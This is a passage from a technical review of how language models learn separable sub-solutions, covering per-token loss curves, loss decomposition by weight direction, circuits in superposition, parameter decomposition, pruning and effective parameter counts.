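Here $\tau_i$ is the time of the drop, $\Delta_i$ its size and $\lambda_i$ its sharpness. The fits allow a negative $\Delta_i$, so they can also describe forgetting. When Wang and colleagues lined the drops up by their times, the average shapes looked much the same for tokens learned early and late. They then replaced every token's drop with one shared shape $g$ and rebuilt the slope of the total loss from the distribution of learning times $p(\tau)$:

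$$-\frac{dL}{dt}\approx\int p(\tau)\,g(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

The reconstruction closely matched the measured slope. In four further runs with a small model, which varied the data and how text was split into tokens, the reconstruction explained 95.5 to 98.8% of the variation in the slope.

This is good evidence that a language model learns different tokens at very different times. The model learned common words before rare ones, general prose before code, and tokens it could predict from a short context before those that needed a long one. The match is weaker evidence that the model learns each token suddenly, since almost any shape for $g$ that is narrow compared with the spread of learning times gives the same total. One sigmoid per token also cannot represent a token whose prediction improves in two stages, or improves, gets worse and recovers.

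In the Domino model, every skill takes equally long to learn. In the skill model of Nam and colleagues, a skill that arrives ten times later also takes ten times as long to complete. If the shared shape has the same width in training steps for early and late tokens, it fits the Domino model better. Averages over many tokens can hide differences in width, so the comparison would have to use the individual fits.

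Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to choose training data. Showing a model more texts whose tokens it was about to learn made the loss on unseen text fall 11% faster. A second scheme, which fitted a smooth power law to each text's loss, gave a similar speed-up of about 12%, so the gain doesn't depend on learning being stepwise.

### Splitting a token's loss by direction

Predicting a token may require several sub-solutions, and the token's loss curve then adds up their effects. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) tries to separate these effects with a method called POLCA.

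1. **Choose directions.** At regular checkpoints, find the direction in weight space along which the slope of the total loss changes fastest, keeping each new direction perpendicular to those already chosen. Discard any direction along which training raised the average loss.
2. **Assign the loss changes.** For each token $x$ and direction $b$, multiply the slope of the token's loss along $b$ by the distance that the weights moved along $b$, and add a correction for curvature:

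$$\Delta_b(x,t)=\langle b,\nabla L_x(\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle+\tfrac12\,c_b(x,t)\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle^2$$

3. **Cluster the curves.** Add up these changes over time to get one curve per token and direction. For each direction, drop the tokens whose curve ends higher than it began, and group the others by the similarity of their curves.

Suppose the weights move one unit along each of two perpendicular directions, and a token's loss has a slope of −0.3 along the first and +0.2 along the second. Ignoring curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2. The token's ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.1.

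Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested the method on a task with known parts. They trained a three-layer transformer to add three-digit numbers and labelled each digit of the answer by its position and by whether it received a carry from the column to its right. Clustering the plain loss curves largely recovered the positions, because the model learns different columns at different times, but it didn't recover carrying. The table gives the purity of the best carry cluster, meaning the share of its digits that received a carry, and the share of all clusters whose average break came after step 1,000, when the total loss had levelled off:

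| Curves clustered | Best purity for carrying | Clusters with a late break |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Change in plain loss | 0.524 | 0% |
| Loss split by single weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| Loss split by random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA, checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 30.4% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

A purity of 0.514 is close to chance. With random digits, 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits receive a carry, so a cluster based only on the column would score nearly as high. POLCA's best cluster is far purer and contained 74% of the carries, excluding tokens the clustering algorithm marked as outliers.

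The comparison with plain loss favours POLCA, because POLCA takes the best cluster from up to 50 directions, while plain loss gets one clustering. Random directions are a fairer baseline, and they reached a purity of 0.902. Separating carries from other digits therefore depends mostly on splitting the loss by direction, not on which directions are used, although the late breaks do depend on the curved directions.

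Those late breaks are weaker evidence for sudden learning than the term "hidden breakthroughs" implies. Kangaslahti and colleagues date them with a formula from Chen and colleagues that gives a time for every curve, even a gradual one. For a flat curve with random noise, that time would be random, and in a run of 10,000 steps most random times fall after step 1,000. For a falling curve, the formula as written marks the point where the drop levels off, so a drop with a late break may have begun earlier.

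In one study, researchers trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and analyzed its loss on 12,600 tokens. Of 30 directions, 26 lowered the average loss, and 22 of these had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases that were items in a list. Clustering tokens by their plain loss revealed little beyond the later pieces of nouns that span several tokens.

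There are no known correct answers to check these clusters against. The researchers counted a cluster as simple if one or two parts of speech covered 70% of its tokens at a given position, then refined the labels by hand. A good control would apply the same rule to random groups of tokens of the same sizes to measure how often a simple description fits by chance.

The tokens that the method drops may be as informative as the clusters. On average, a direction that lowered the mean loss raised the loss on 53% of tokens on Wikipedia and 47% in the addition task. These figures would be close to zero if each direction carried one sub-solution that helped some tokens and did not affect the rest.

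### When one token's gain is another's loss

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured this conflict directly. Early in training, the loss of a language model falls quickly and then slows down abruptly. In their models, which had 14 to 472 million parameters, the slowdown came after roughly 5,000 to 6,000 steps. Let $\Delta\ell_i$ be the change in the loss on token $i$ between two checkpoints. They define the average size $M$ of these changes over $n$ tokens, and the share $D$ of them that cancels out:

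$$M=\frac1n\sum_i|\Delta\ell_i|,\qquad D=1-\frac{|\sum_i\Delta\ell_i|}{\sum_i|\Delta\ell_i|},\qquad |\Delta L|=M\,(1-D)$$

During the slowdown, $M$ fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would slow progress by a factor of 1.5. $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would slow it by a factor of ten. For every 100 units of improvement on some tokens, others worsened by about 33 units before the slowdown and about 90 after it. The gradients of different tokens also became more opposed. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning. It was milder in larger models, perhaps because they have more directions in which a weight update helps many tokens at once.

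Widespread opposition between tokens is a serious problem for the idea that networks learn sub-solutions separately. The quanta theory assumes that examples which don't need a quantum have, on average, no effect on how the network learns it, and this opposition makes that assumption doubtful.

Cancellation can also arise inside a single sub-solution. Suppose that a certain phrase continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time, and that a model moves from predicting 50% for each to predicting the correct proportions. Its loss on each "tea" falls by 0.34 and its loss on each "coffee" rises by 0.51. The average loss improves by 0.08, yet $D$ is 0.79. This happens without any forgetting or competition between circuits, because the probabilities have to add up to one and a better forecast therefore gives some of the actual outcomes a lower probability. Chang and colleagues similarly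 say that forgetting need not mean that the model got worse.

Random fluctuation has a similar effect. If each token's loss changes by a small shared improvement plus independent noise, $D$ is 0.95 when the improvement is about 4% of the noise's standard deviation. Mircea and colleagues mainly compare step $t$ with step $2t$, and they found more cancellation over shorter intervals, so some of the opposition evens out over time. To isolate real competition, researchers could use artificial text with known probabilities and measure each context's expected loss instead of the loss on the token that happened to follow.

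Other recent work suggests that the conflict isn't only noise. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes language models that learn a rule early and lose it later in the same run, even though the data still contain evidence for it. The paper proposes that a competing tendency displaces the rule, which noise wouldn't do. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares models already trained on language with randomly initialized models when both are trained on numerical time series. The pretrained models had well-aligned gradients across different series from the first step. The randomly initialized models had almost no alignment until between steps 64 and 256, and their loss began to fall only then. How much examples help or hinder one another therefore depends on what the network has already learned.

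*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that late in training, a growing share of examples push the weights away from their final values. This is weaker evidence, because a step away from the final weights does not necessarily raise the loss on anything.

### Controls for other explanations

The choice of directions can create or remove an apparent conflict. In the example with slopes of −0.3 and +0.2, turning the two axes by 45 degrees removes the conflict without changing the training step. The whole movement then lies along one new axis, which accounts for the full improvement of 0.1, and the other accounts for none. Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice of directions as an open question and note that one direction may mix several concepts.

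As a control, researchers could choose the directions using one set of examples, then check whether the clusters reappear on other examples and in runs with different starting weights. As a second control, they could undo the movement along one direction in the trained network. If that direction encodes the skill of carrying digits, the network's answers should worsen much more on problems that require carrying than on others.

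How sharp a change looks during training depends on the measure. Suppose the gap between a model's scores for the right word and its only rival rises steadily from −5 to 5. The probability of the right word then jumps from 10% to 90% within the middle 44% of that rise, while the cross-entropy loss falls almost steadily from the start and levels off later. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) found sharp jumps in a measure that combined a model's predictions with the geometry of its token embeddings. The jumps occurred even when the embeddings were frozen, so they had to come from the final softmax. A convincing break should therefore appear in the raw scores and the loss as well as in accuracy. Chen and colleagues made a check of this kind, and the breaks they had found also appeared in continuous measures. The check also needs a measure of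 the model's internals, because a gradual mechanism can lie behind a sudden capability, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes.

The choice of time axis matters as much. A loss that decays as $e^{-t/1000}$ falls fastest at the first step and has no plateau. Plotted against the logarithm of time, the same loss looks flat until about step 100, drops, and levels off after about step 2,300. Many studies of language models use logarithmic time axes because so much changes early in training. Researchers can check for this illusion by plotting the curve on both linear and logarithmic time axes and by testing whether a sigmoid fits better than a plain exponential decay. Chen and colleagues also replaced training steps on the horizontal axis with the overall size of the weights, and the breaks in their curves remained.

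When checkpoints are sparse, two sub-solutions that form between the same two checkpoints seem to arrive together, even if one formed first. Chang and colleagues saved their models every 100 steps at first but only every 25,000 steps at the end. POLCA also becomes less accurate as checkpoints get farther apart, because its approximation multiplies a slope at one checkpoint by the distance to the next. Kangaslahti and colleagues could save small models very often, but expect that they may have to use fewer checkpoints for larger ones.

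If checkpoints are too far apart to show what happens during a drop in loss, researchers can restart training from the checkpoint before the drop, with the same data and optimiser state, and save the weights more often. This takes little compute. They can also remove every second checkpoint from a densely recorded run and repeat the analysis. If the order of events changes, the original spacing was probably too coarse to establish it.

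## Whether the parts can be found in the finished weights

One way to test whether sub-solutions can be removed separately is to delete neurons or attention heads, as most ablations do. But there is no particular reason to expect training to give each sub-solution its own neurons. If circuits share neurons, this test can fail even when the circuits are completely distinct in the weights.

### Many circuits in the same neurons

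A network can represent more features of its input than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many neurons. This works as long as few features are present at once. Researchers call this superposition, and networks can also compute this way. In 2024, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* described a one-layer network that checks every pair among $m$ features for whether both are present, using about $m^{2/3}$ neurons. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, checking all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features would take 100 neurons.

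In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended the idea from single logical operations to whole small networks. They argued that how many small networks fit into a large one depends on the small networks' total parameter count, not their neuron count. Some of their mathematics was wrong because the errors grew too fast from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) fixed it by changing the construction.

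Let there be $T$ circuits, each a small network with $d$ neurons per layer, inside a large network with $D$ neurons per layer. At most $z$ circuits are in use on any input. Each circuit neuron has copies in $S$ neurons of the large network, and no two circuit neurons share more than one of these. Layer $l$ of the large network then has the weights

$$W^l=\sum_{t=1}^{T}E_t^l\,w_t^l\,U_t^{l-1}$$

where $w_t^l$ holds the circuit's own weights, $U_t^{l-1}$ averages the copies from the layer before, and $E_t^l$ spreads the result over the next set of copies.

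Because circuits share neurons, the active ones leak into the idle ones, and the leak returns as noise one layer later. The construction controls this by requiring idle circuits to ignore small disturbances. ReLU units make that possible by cutting negative values to zero. From the second layer on, the typical error in an active circuit, relative to its signal, is about

$$\epsilon_l\approx\sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}$$

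Keeping the worst errors small as well limits the number of circuits to roughly

$$T_{\max}\approx\frac{D^2}{z^2d^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. A layer of the large network has $D^2$ weights and a layer of a circuit has $d^2$, so this is a limit on parameters.

With $D=10{,}000$, $d=10$ and $z=3$, 1,000 circuits would fit if each had its own neurons. Sharing neurons raises the limit to about 111,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 circuits, well below that limit, the typical error is 0.17 in the second layer and 0.35 in the fifth. If noise could pass freely between idle circuits, each layer would instead multiply the error by about 3.2.

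In this example, each circuit neuron can have at most ten copies, so each neuron of the large network serves 100 circuits. Deleting the ten copies of one circuit neuron would also remove a copy from 990 other circuits. Subtracting the term $E_t^l\,w_t^l\,U_t^{l-1}$ from each layer's weights removes the same circuit without changing the other terms. Each circuit can therefore be removed separately, but only by someone who knows which combination of weights to subtract.

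This construction describes what weights can do, but training may not find such an arrangement. The construction also treats circuits as independent. According to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the capacity result might not carry over directly if some circuits take the outputs of others as inputs, as connecting components do.

It tentatively predicts that each circuit uses only a small fraction of the neurons, because any connection that carries signal also carries noise. The evidence from trained toy networks is mixed. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found dense circuits in a network that had learned the pairs task. For any two inputs, the neurons fell into four classes by their responses, and a weighted sum of the classes gave roughly the right answer. In preliminary runs mentioned in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, toy networks with one computing layer also had dense circuits, but the circuits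 became sparse when the researcher added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits in real language models use few neurons. It repeats a case study that had used learned features, this time with plain neurons, and gets similar results. This is compatible with superposition, because a circuit can use few neurons while each of those neurons serves many circuits.

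### Writing the weights as a sum

If the weights are a sum of circuits, a search might recover the terms. Parameter decomposition writes all the weights $\theta$ as a sum of weight components $P_c$, each a full set of weights for the whole network. Any set of numbers can be written as a sum in endless ways, so the method adds two requirements. A small set $A(x)$ of components has to be enough to reproduce the network's output on each input $x$, and each component has to be simple, which in practice means low rank and few layers:

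$$\theta=\sum_cP_c,\qquad f\Big(x;\sum_{c\in A(x)}P_c\Big)\approx f(x;\theta)$$

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method of this kind, which uses gradients to estimate how strongly each component affects the output. It keeps the components with the largest effects, trains them to reproduce the output on their own, and penalises components of high rank. Researchers must choose in advance how many components to keep.

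The successor, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), splits each weight matrix into rank-1 components and trains a second, small network to predict how much each one matters. Call this importance $g_c(x)$, a number from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies component $c$ by

$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 always stays in full. One with importance 0 can end up anywhere between absent and fully present, and the output has to stay the same regardless. A penalty on importance pushes the method to declare as many components as possible unnecessary.

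Removing unneeded components by random amounts prevents a lookup table from passing the test. Such a table could have one made-up component per training example, which gives the right output for that example but has nothing to do with how the network works. The table would pass if unneeded components were always removed completely, but when some of them remain, their effects add up and ruin the output. The requirement is therefore a strict form of separate removability, because it covers every combination of unneeded components.

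Redundant circuits are awkward for a method that labels parts of a network unnecessary when removing them together leaves the output unchanged. If either of two circuits can do a job, the method can't label both unnecessary, because removing both would change the output. It can label one necessary and the other unnecessary, but its rule doesn't determine which. The decomposition could then describe the network as using one circuit when it has two.

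Researchers developed both methods on toy networks whose parts they largely knew. In one network, five features pass through a bottleneck of two numbers. In another, 50 neurons compute 100 simple functions, one for each input.

| Toy network | Attribution-based method | Stochastic method |
|---|---|---|
| Five features, two numbers | 5 components, about 11% too small | 5 components of the right size |
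| The same with a layer that copies the two numbers | Fails | 5 components, plus 2 for the copying layer |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons: input weights | 100 components | 100 components |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons: output weights | 100 components | One block of rank 50 |

Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-1 parts, could find at most two parts in the first network.

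Braun and colleagues also tested removal in the network with 100 functions by deleting half the components at a time. The output hardly changed if the components for the active inputs were kept, and changed a great deal if they were deleted. The separation wasn't perfect, because some components also carried part of a second function, and deleting them damaged that second function.

The last row of the table calls for caution, because the number of parts a method finds can depend on its settings. Before running the stochastic method, its developers were unsure whether the output weights were 100 parts or one, even though they had designed the task. They now believe the earlier method split the weights because it kept a badly chosen number of components. But the stochastic method also splits them into about 100 when the penalty on importance is too strong. The components then reproduce the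 network's output poorly, which is at least a sign that something is wrong.

### Taking a language model apart

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a whole four-layer transformer language model with 67 million parameters. They replaced some of the random removals with adversarial ones, in which an optimiser searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded components whose removal does the most damage. About 10,000 rank-1 components remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. In a separate set of runs, making eight times as many components available left the number in use almost unchanged. This is encouraging, because a method that divided the weights arbitrarily would probably have used more components when more were available.

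The reconstruction is partial:

| Components kept | Loss | Share of training after which the original model had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The model's last improvements in loss are small but take most of the training, and the components marked as important don't account for many of them. If the model learns rare skills late, as the quanta theory predicts, those may be the skills these components leave out. Comparing the loss on early-learned and late-learned tokens would show whether this is true.

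The adversarial test gives a worse result. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the model's predictions had moved by a substantial KL divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps the figure was 40, enough to ruin the predictions. So some combinations of the supposedly unneeded components can't be removed without damage. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think every combination should be removable, because in a network with superposition, many idle circuits each have a small effect, and an adversary can find a combination in which these effects add up. They admit that they can't say how much robustness a faithful decomposition should have.

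The components correspond to recognisable jobs, and many of these jobs are spread across several attention heads. In the second layer, one query component and one key component together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Deleting the query component sharply reduced this attention, while deleting any other query component in the layer changed it very little. Dong counted the heads that copying requires, but if several heads share the previous-token step, deleting any one of them may not stop it, and the count would then be too low.

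Editing a component can also change a model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote a component that helps complete emoticons, so that the model would put an "o" after the colon. The edit worked but had some side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case.

It is doubtful whether the method works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared it with a method of their own on one weight matrix from each of three models. Their method ties every weight component to a pattern in the model's activity and trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, not of the whole model. A language model acting as judge then saw four texts on which a component was active and one from a different component, and had to pick out the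 odd one. Guessing gives 0.20. They also deleted the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured how far the damage stayed on that feature, relative to deleting random components:

| Model | Judge's accuracy, Cao's method | Judge's accuracy, adversarial method | Precision of deletion, Cao's method | Precision of deletion, adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
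| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

A precision of 1 is no better than chance, so the adversarial method found nothing in these models that one could usefully delete. However, the developers of a competing method ran this comparison, and they may not have tuned the adversarial method as carefully as its own developers would. Their method also achieves less in absolute terms than the ratios imply. On Qwen-3-8B, the chosen feature changed by about a twentieth as much as the other features did. Cao and colleagues also dropped both the requirement that the components add up to the original weights and the test of removing them in many combinations. Their components describe what a matrix does on typical text, which is a weaker claim than that the matrix is the sum of those components.

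Removing components did work on a circuit that earlier research had already mapped. In an induction head of GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found a query component that responds to names and a key component that responds to the tokens after names. Deleting this pair suppressed the head's usual attention pattern.

### Skills that pruning does not separate

Pruning, which deletes whole neurons, gives less favourable results. Michaud and colleagues, who used composed parity tasks to show that learning can depend on simpler parts, also tried to cut a network down to some of its skills. They trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks, each with three small parities and their combination. They then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first family's combined task and retrained briefly on that task alone. The retraining was too short to learn the task from scratch, so any recovery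 had to come from surviving circuits.

Pruning that preserved the first combination often preserved the second too. Even after the heaviest pruning that the first could withstand, a little extra training restored some performance on the second. How entangled the two were depended strongly on the random starting weights, and in some networks they could be separated cleanly. Two networks can therefore learn the same tasks equally well but differ in whether those tasks can be separated by neuron.

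The picture changed when they first trained the network further on the first combination with an added penalty:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains the weights of one neuron, so the penalty pushes whole neurons to zero. The network became sparse, and the second combination could not be recovered after pruning. This is a useful way to make a narrow network, but it provides little evidence about whether the two skills were separate before the extra training. That training included no examples of the second family, so the penalty would have erased that skill however the network had stored it.

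Michaud and colleagues tried to prune Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, so that it kept only its ability to predict Python code. Deleting the neurons with the smallest estimated effect on Python worked no better than deleting neurons at random, once both networks had been trained a moderate amount further. The model seems to have no compact set of Python neurons, or at least none that this estimate identifies. The researchers acknowledge that their pruning strategy was simple. Python may also be too broad a target, since code contains English comments, names and repeated passages, and predicting it probably uses much of the model's general ability to predict text.

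Both experiments test whether skills occupy separate neurons. Pruning would also fail in the worked example with 10,000 circuits, because every neuron is part of 100 of them, even though each circuit is a separate term in the weights. The pruning results therefore count against skills occupying separate neurons, but not against the existence of parts.

In an older approach, researchers freeze a trained network and learn a mask, an on-off switch for every weight, that leaves on as few weights as possible while preserving performance on one subtask. If two subtasks need the same operation, overlapping masks suggest that the network reuses one circuit for both. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber concluded from such masks in 2021 that common networks often fail to reuse their modules. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick reported in 2023 that networks often solve subtasks in separate subnetworks, and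 that deleting one subnetwork can leave another working. The two findings are compatible because a network can have removable parts and still contain two copies of the same part.

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that masks find a network's real mechanisms. A mask is learned with all the other weights fully switched off, so it would probably fail a test that switches some of them partly back on. It also treats single weights as the smallest units, so it can't separate two circuits that use the same weight.

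*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) takes the pessimistic view furthest. Its fractured entangled representation hypothesis holds that conventional training tends to break what should be one function into several redundant fragments. These fragments also become entangled with those of other functions, so behaviours that should be independent interfere with one another. If this is right, decomposing a network should reveal some jobs that are duplicated across several components, and some components that do several jobs.

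The 67-million-parameter model has examples of both. One key component responds to words such as "there" and "it" that often come before a form of "to be", and another responds to "it" alone. Both work with the same query component, and their roles mostly overlap. Some other components seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative. These are a few cases among thousands of components, most of which looked specialised. They therefore fit a mild version of the hypothesis better than a sweeping one.

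### When a decomposition fails

A failed decomposition could mean that the network has no parts, that the method can't find them, or that training produced parts which later became inseparable.

If a search doesn't find the parts, the method is the first thing to suspect, because it can fail even when the parts are known. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a hand-built network with 64 circuits in layers of 21 neurons. The circuits form groups of eight that share their source or target neurons, so the weights of a whole group add up to a single rank-1 matrix. A method that only minimises the number of components in use therefore leaves each group whole and reports 8 parts instead of 64. They added a penalty on components that many inputs use, which favours splitting such groups, but they don't claim that it is the best measure of simplicity. On Gemma-2-2B, one technique found nothing meaningful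 in a matrix where another did, which also points to the method.

To conclude that a network has no parts, researchers would need a method that has already succeeded on a comparable network with known parts. Bushnaq and Mendel suggest building such networks by hand, with many circuits in superposition. If a method recovers the planted circuits but finds nothing in a trained network of the same size, that would be evidence that the trained network has no parts.

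Parts can also become invisible without anything happening to them. In the deep linear network of Saxe and colleagues, training learns a mode of strength 4 well before one of strength 1. The finished network computes

$$W=4\,u_1v_1^{\top}+u_2v_2^{\top}$$

If every input contains both patterns, every output needs both terms. The same $W$ can be split into a sum of two rank-1 matrices in infinitely many ways, and a rule that selects for rarely used components gives no basis for choosing among them. Applying it would yield one block of rank 2, much like the block of rank 50 in the toy network. Singular value decomposition would recover the two modes here, because they are perpendicular and differ in strength, but it fails on circuits in superposition. A network can therefore learn two sub-solutions separately without this being detectable from how the finished network uses its weights.

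Later training can also blend circuits that were once distinct. In the transformers Singh and colleagues studied, a memory strategy took over the second layer, which the copying strategy had used. Decomposing only the final network would not reveal that it had once used copying.

### Comparing found parts with learned parts

Earlier checkpoints could show whether the parts that a decomposition finds are the parts that training learned. If $\theta_0$ is the starting network, $\theta_t$ a checkpoint and $\theta_{\text{end}}$ the finished network, the progress of component $P_c$ is

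$$a_c(t)=\frac{\langle\theta_t-\theta_0,\,P_c\rangle}{\langle\theta_{\text{end}}-\theta_0,\,P_c\rangle}$$

The measure for each component starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the component is a separately learned part, the measure should rise in one stretch, at about the time when the loss falls on the inputs that need that component. It should rise in several stretches if the component mixes several learned parts. The measure works best when the components are nearly perpendicular, since otherwise the growth of one shows up in the curves of others.

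As future work, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing each training update in terms of the components, to see which existing ones it strengthens or weakens and whether it creates new ones. They also suggest decomposing the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method that finds components by reconstructing the gradients of single examples rather than the weights, and these gradients are closer to what training responds to.

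*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) collects checkpoints from small networks as they learn three tasks, subtracts the starting weights, and finds the few directions that best describe the whole path through weight space. It then rebuilds the final network from these directions and compares the result with that of compressing each weight matrix separately.

Such directions summarise the path but need not be sub-solutions. Suppose two sub-solutions are perpendicular weight changes of equal size, and a network spends a third of training with neither, then a third with only the first, then a third with both. The leading direction of the path is 0.85 of the first plus 0.53 of the second. The method mixes them even though the network learned them one at a time, because it finds the direction of largest movement and does not account for which inputs need which weights.

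Running a full decomposition at several checkpoints would be more informative. If an early checkpoint splits into clean parts and the finished network doesn't, the parts probably merged. If the parts persist, researchers can add one to a checkpoint from before it formed, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns. A part that works there on its own was separately useful when the network learned it, while one that does nothing may need circuits the earlier network lacks.

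## What an effective parameter count measures

If a network consists of parts, we should be able to count the parameters each part uses. The number of stored weights overstates this count because many changes to the weights don't change the network's function. In the rank-1 matrix model, doubling every number in $x$ and halving every number in $y$ produces the same matrix, so the 200 weights determine only 199 independent quantities. An attention head has more redundancy, since its value and output matrices affect the result only through their product. If they pass a state of 768 numbers through a bottleneck of 64, they contain 98,304 weights, but 4,096 degrees of freedom have no effect.

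*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists many more changes of this kind. Some exist only for certain weights or data. If a ReLU unit never becomes active on the data, its outgoing weights can take any value, and if two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. How freely the weights can change without affecting the output on the data therefore differs between solutions in the same network, so no fixed correction to the number of weights gives the effective parameter count.

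### Counting by volume

An effective parameter count measures the slack by volume. Let $w^*$ be trained weights at a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than $\varepsilon$ above that minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume:

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\big)^{m-1},\qquad \lambda=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{d\ln V(\varepsilon)}{d\ln\varepsilon}$$

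The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the effective parameter count is $2\lambda$. The whole number $m$ is the multiplicity, and the logarithm disappears when $m = 1$. The statistician Sumio Watanabe found this law for a model's whole space of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single solution in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

Suppose that a network has $N$ weights, each between −1 and 1, and that only $k$ of them affect the loss:

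$$L=w_1^2+\dots+w_k^2$$

For the loss to stay below $\varepsilon$, those $k$ weights must lie in a ball of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$, whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{k/2}$. Each free weight multiplies the volume by 2, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. So $\lambda=k/2$, and the effective parameter count is $k$, the number of constrained weights. Making the loss steeper along one weight changes the constant factor $C$ but not the exponent, so in the limit as $\varepsilon\to0$, a weight counts in full however slightly the loss depends on it.

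Lau and colleagues also express the coefficient in bits. Halving the permitted error divides the volume of good weights by $2^\lambda$, so locating them takes $\lambda$ more bits. With an effective count of 200, $\lambda$ is 100, so each halving requires 100 more bits.

Statisticians have another reason to call this a parameter count. Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner, which averages over all weights according to how well they fit the data, has an expected extra loss on new data of about $\lambda/n$ after $n$ examples. In an ordinary model without slack, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. An effective count of 200 therefore means $\lambda = 100$, which gives an extra loss of about 0.01 after 10,000 examples. Nobody has proved a similar result for gradient descent.

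### When free directions interfere

Take a linear network with one weight in each of two layers, and let its target be zero. Its loss is

$$L=w_1^2\,w_2^2$$

This is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect solutions form a cross. From the centre of the cross, one can change $w_1$ or $w_2$ freely, but not both. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with loss below $\varepsilon$ is

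$$V(\varepsilon)=4\sqrt\varepsilon+4\int_{\sqrt\varepsilon}^{1}\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{w_1}\,dw_1=4\sqrt\varepsilon\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\Big)$$

The exponent is ½ and the multiplicity is 2, so the effective count is 1, even though the loss is flat along both axes.

In general, half the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is only a lower bound on the learning coefficient. Each nonzero eigenvalue stands for a direction in which the loss curves upwards, but the Hessian does not capture a loss that rises as a fourth power or only when several weights move together. For the quadratic loss, the number of nonzero eigenvalues is $k$, which is the correct effective parameter count. At the centre of the cross, every second derivative is zero, so the number is 0. At the point $w_1=1$, $w_2=0$, it is 1, although the learning coefficient is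 ½ at both points.

When the loss is a product of even powers, $w_1^{2k_1}w_2^{2k_2}\cdots$, the coefficient is the smallest of the values $1/(2k_j)$, and the multiplicity is the number of weights that share that value. The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ therefore has a coefficient of ¼ and an effective count of ½. A theorem of algebraic geometry guarantees that, for a wide class of models, some change of variables turns the loss into such products. The change also stretches the volume, which modifies the rule. Exact coefficients are rarely known because the change of variables is so hard to find.

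### The count at a chosen loss scale

Trained networks fit this definition badly. Unless the loss is as low as possible, two networks can have the same loss and compute different functions, because one does better on some examples and worse on others. Training also usually stops before the weights reach a minimum. In the limit $\varepsilon\to0$, only changes that leave the loss exactly the same count as free, although a change with a negligible effect arguably should too.

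Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a definition that deals with all three problems. They replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, which compares the outputs under new weights $\theta$ with the network's own outputs under its trained weights $\theta^*$ on the $n$ training inputs. They also stop at a chosen loss scale instead of taking the limit:

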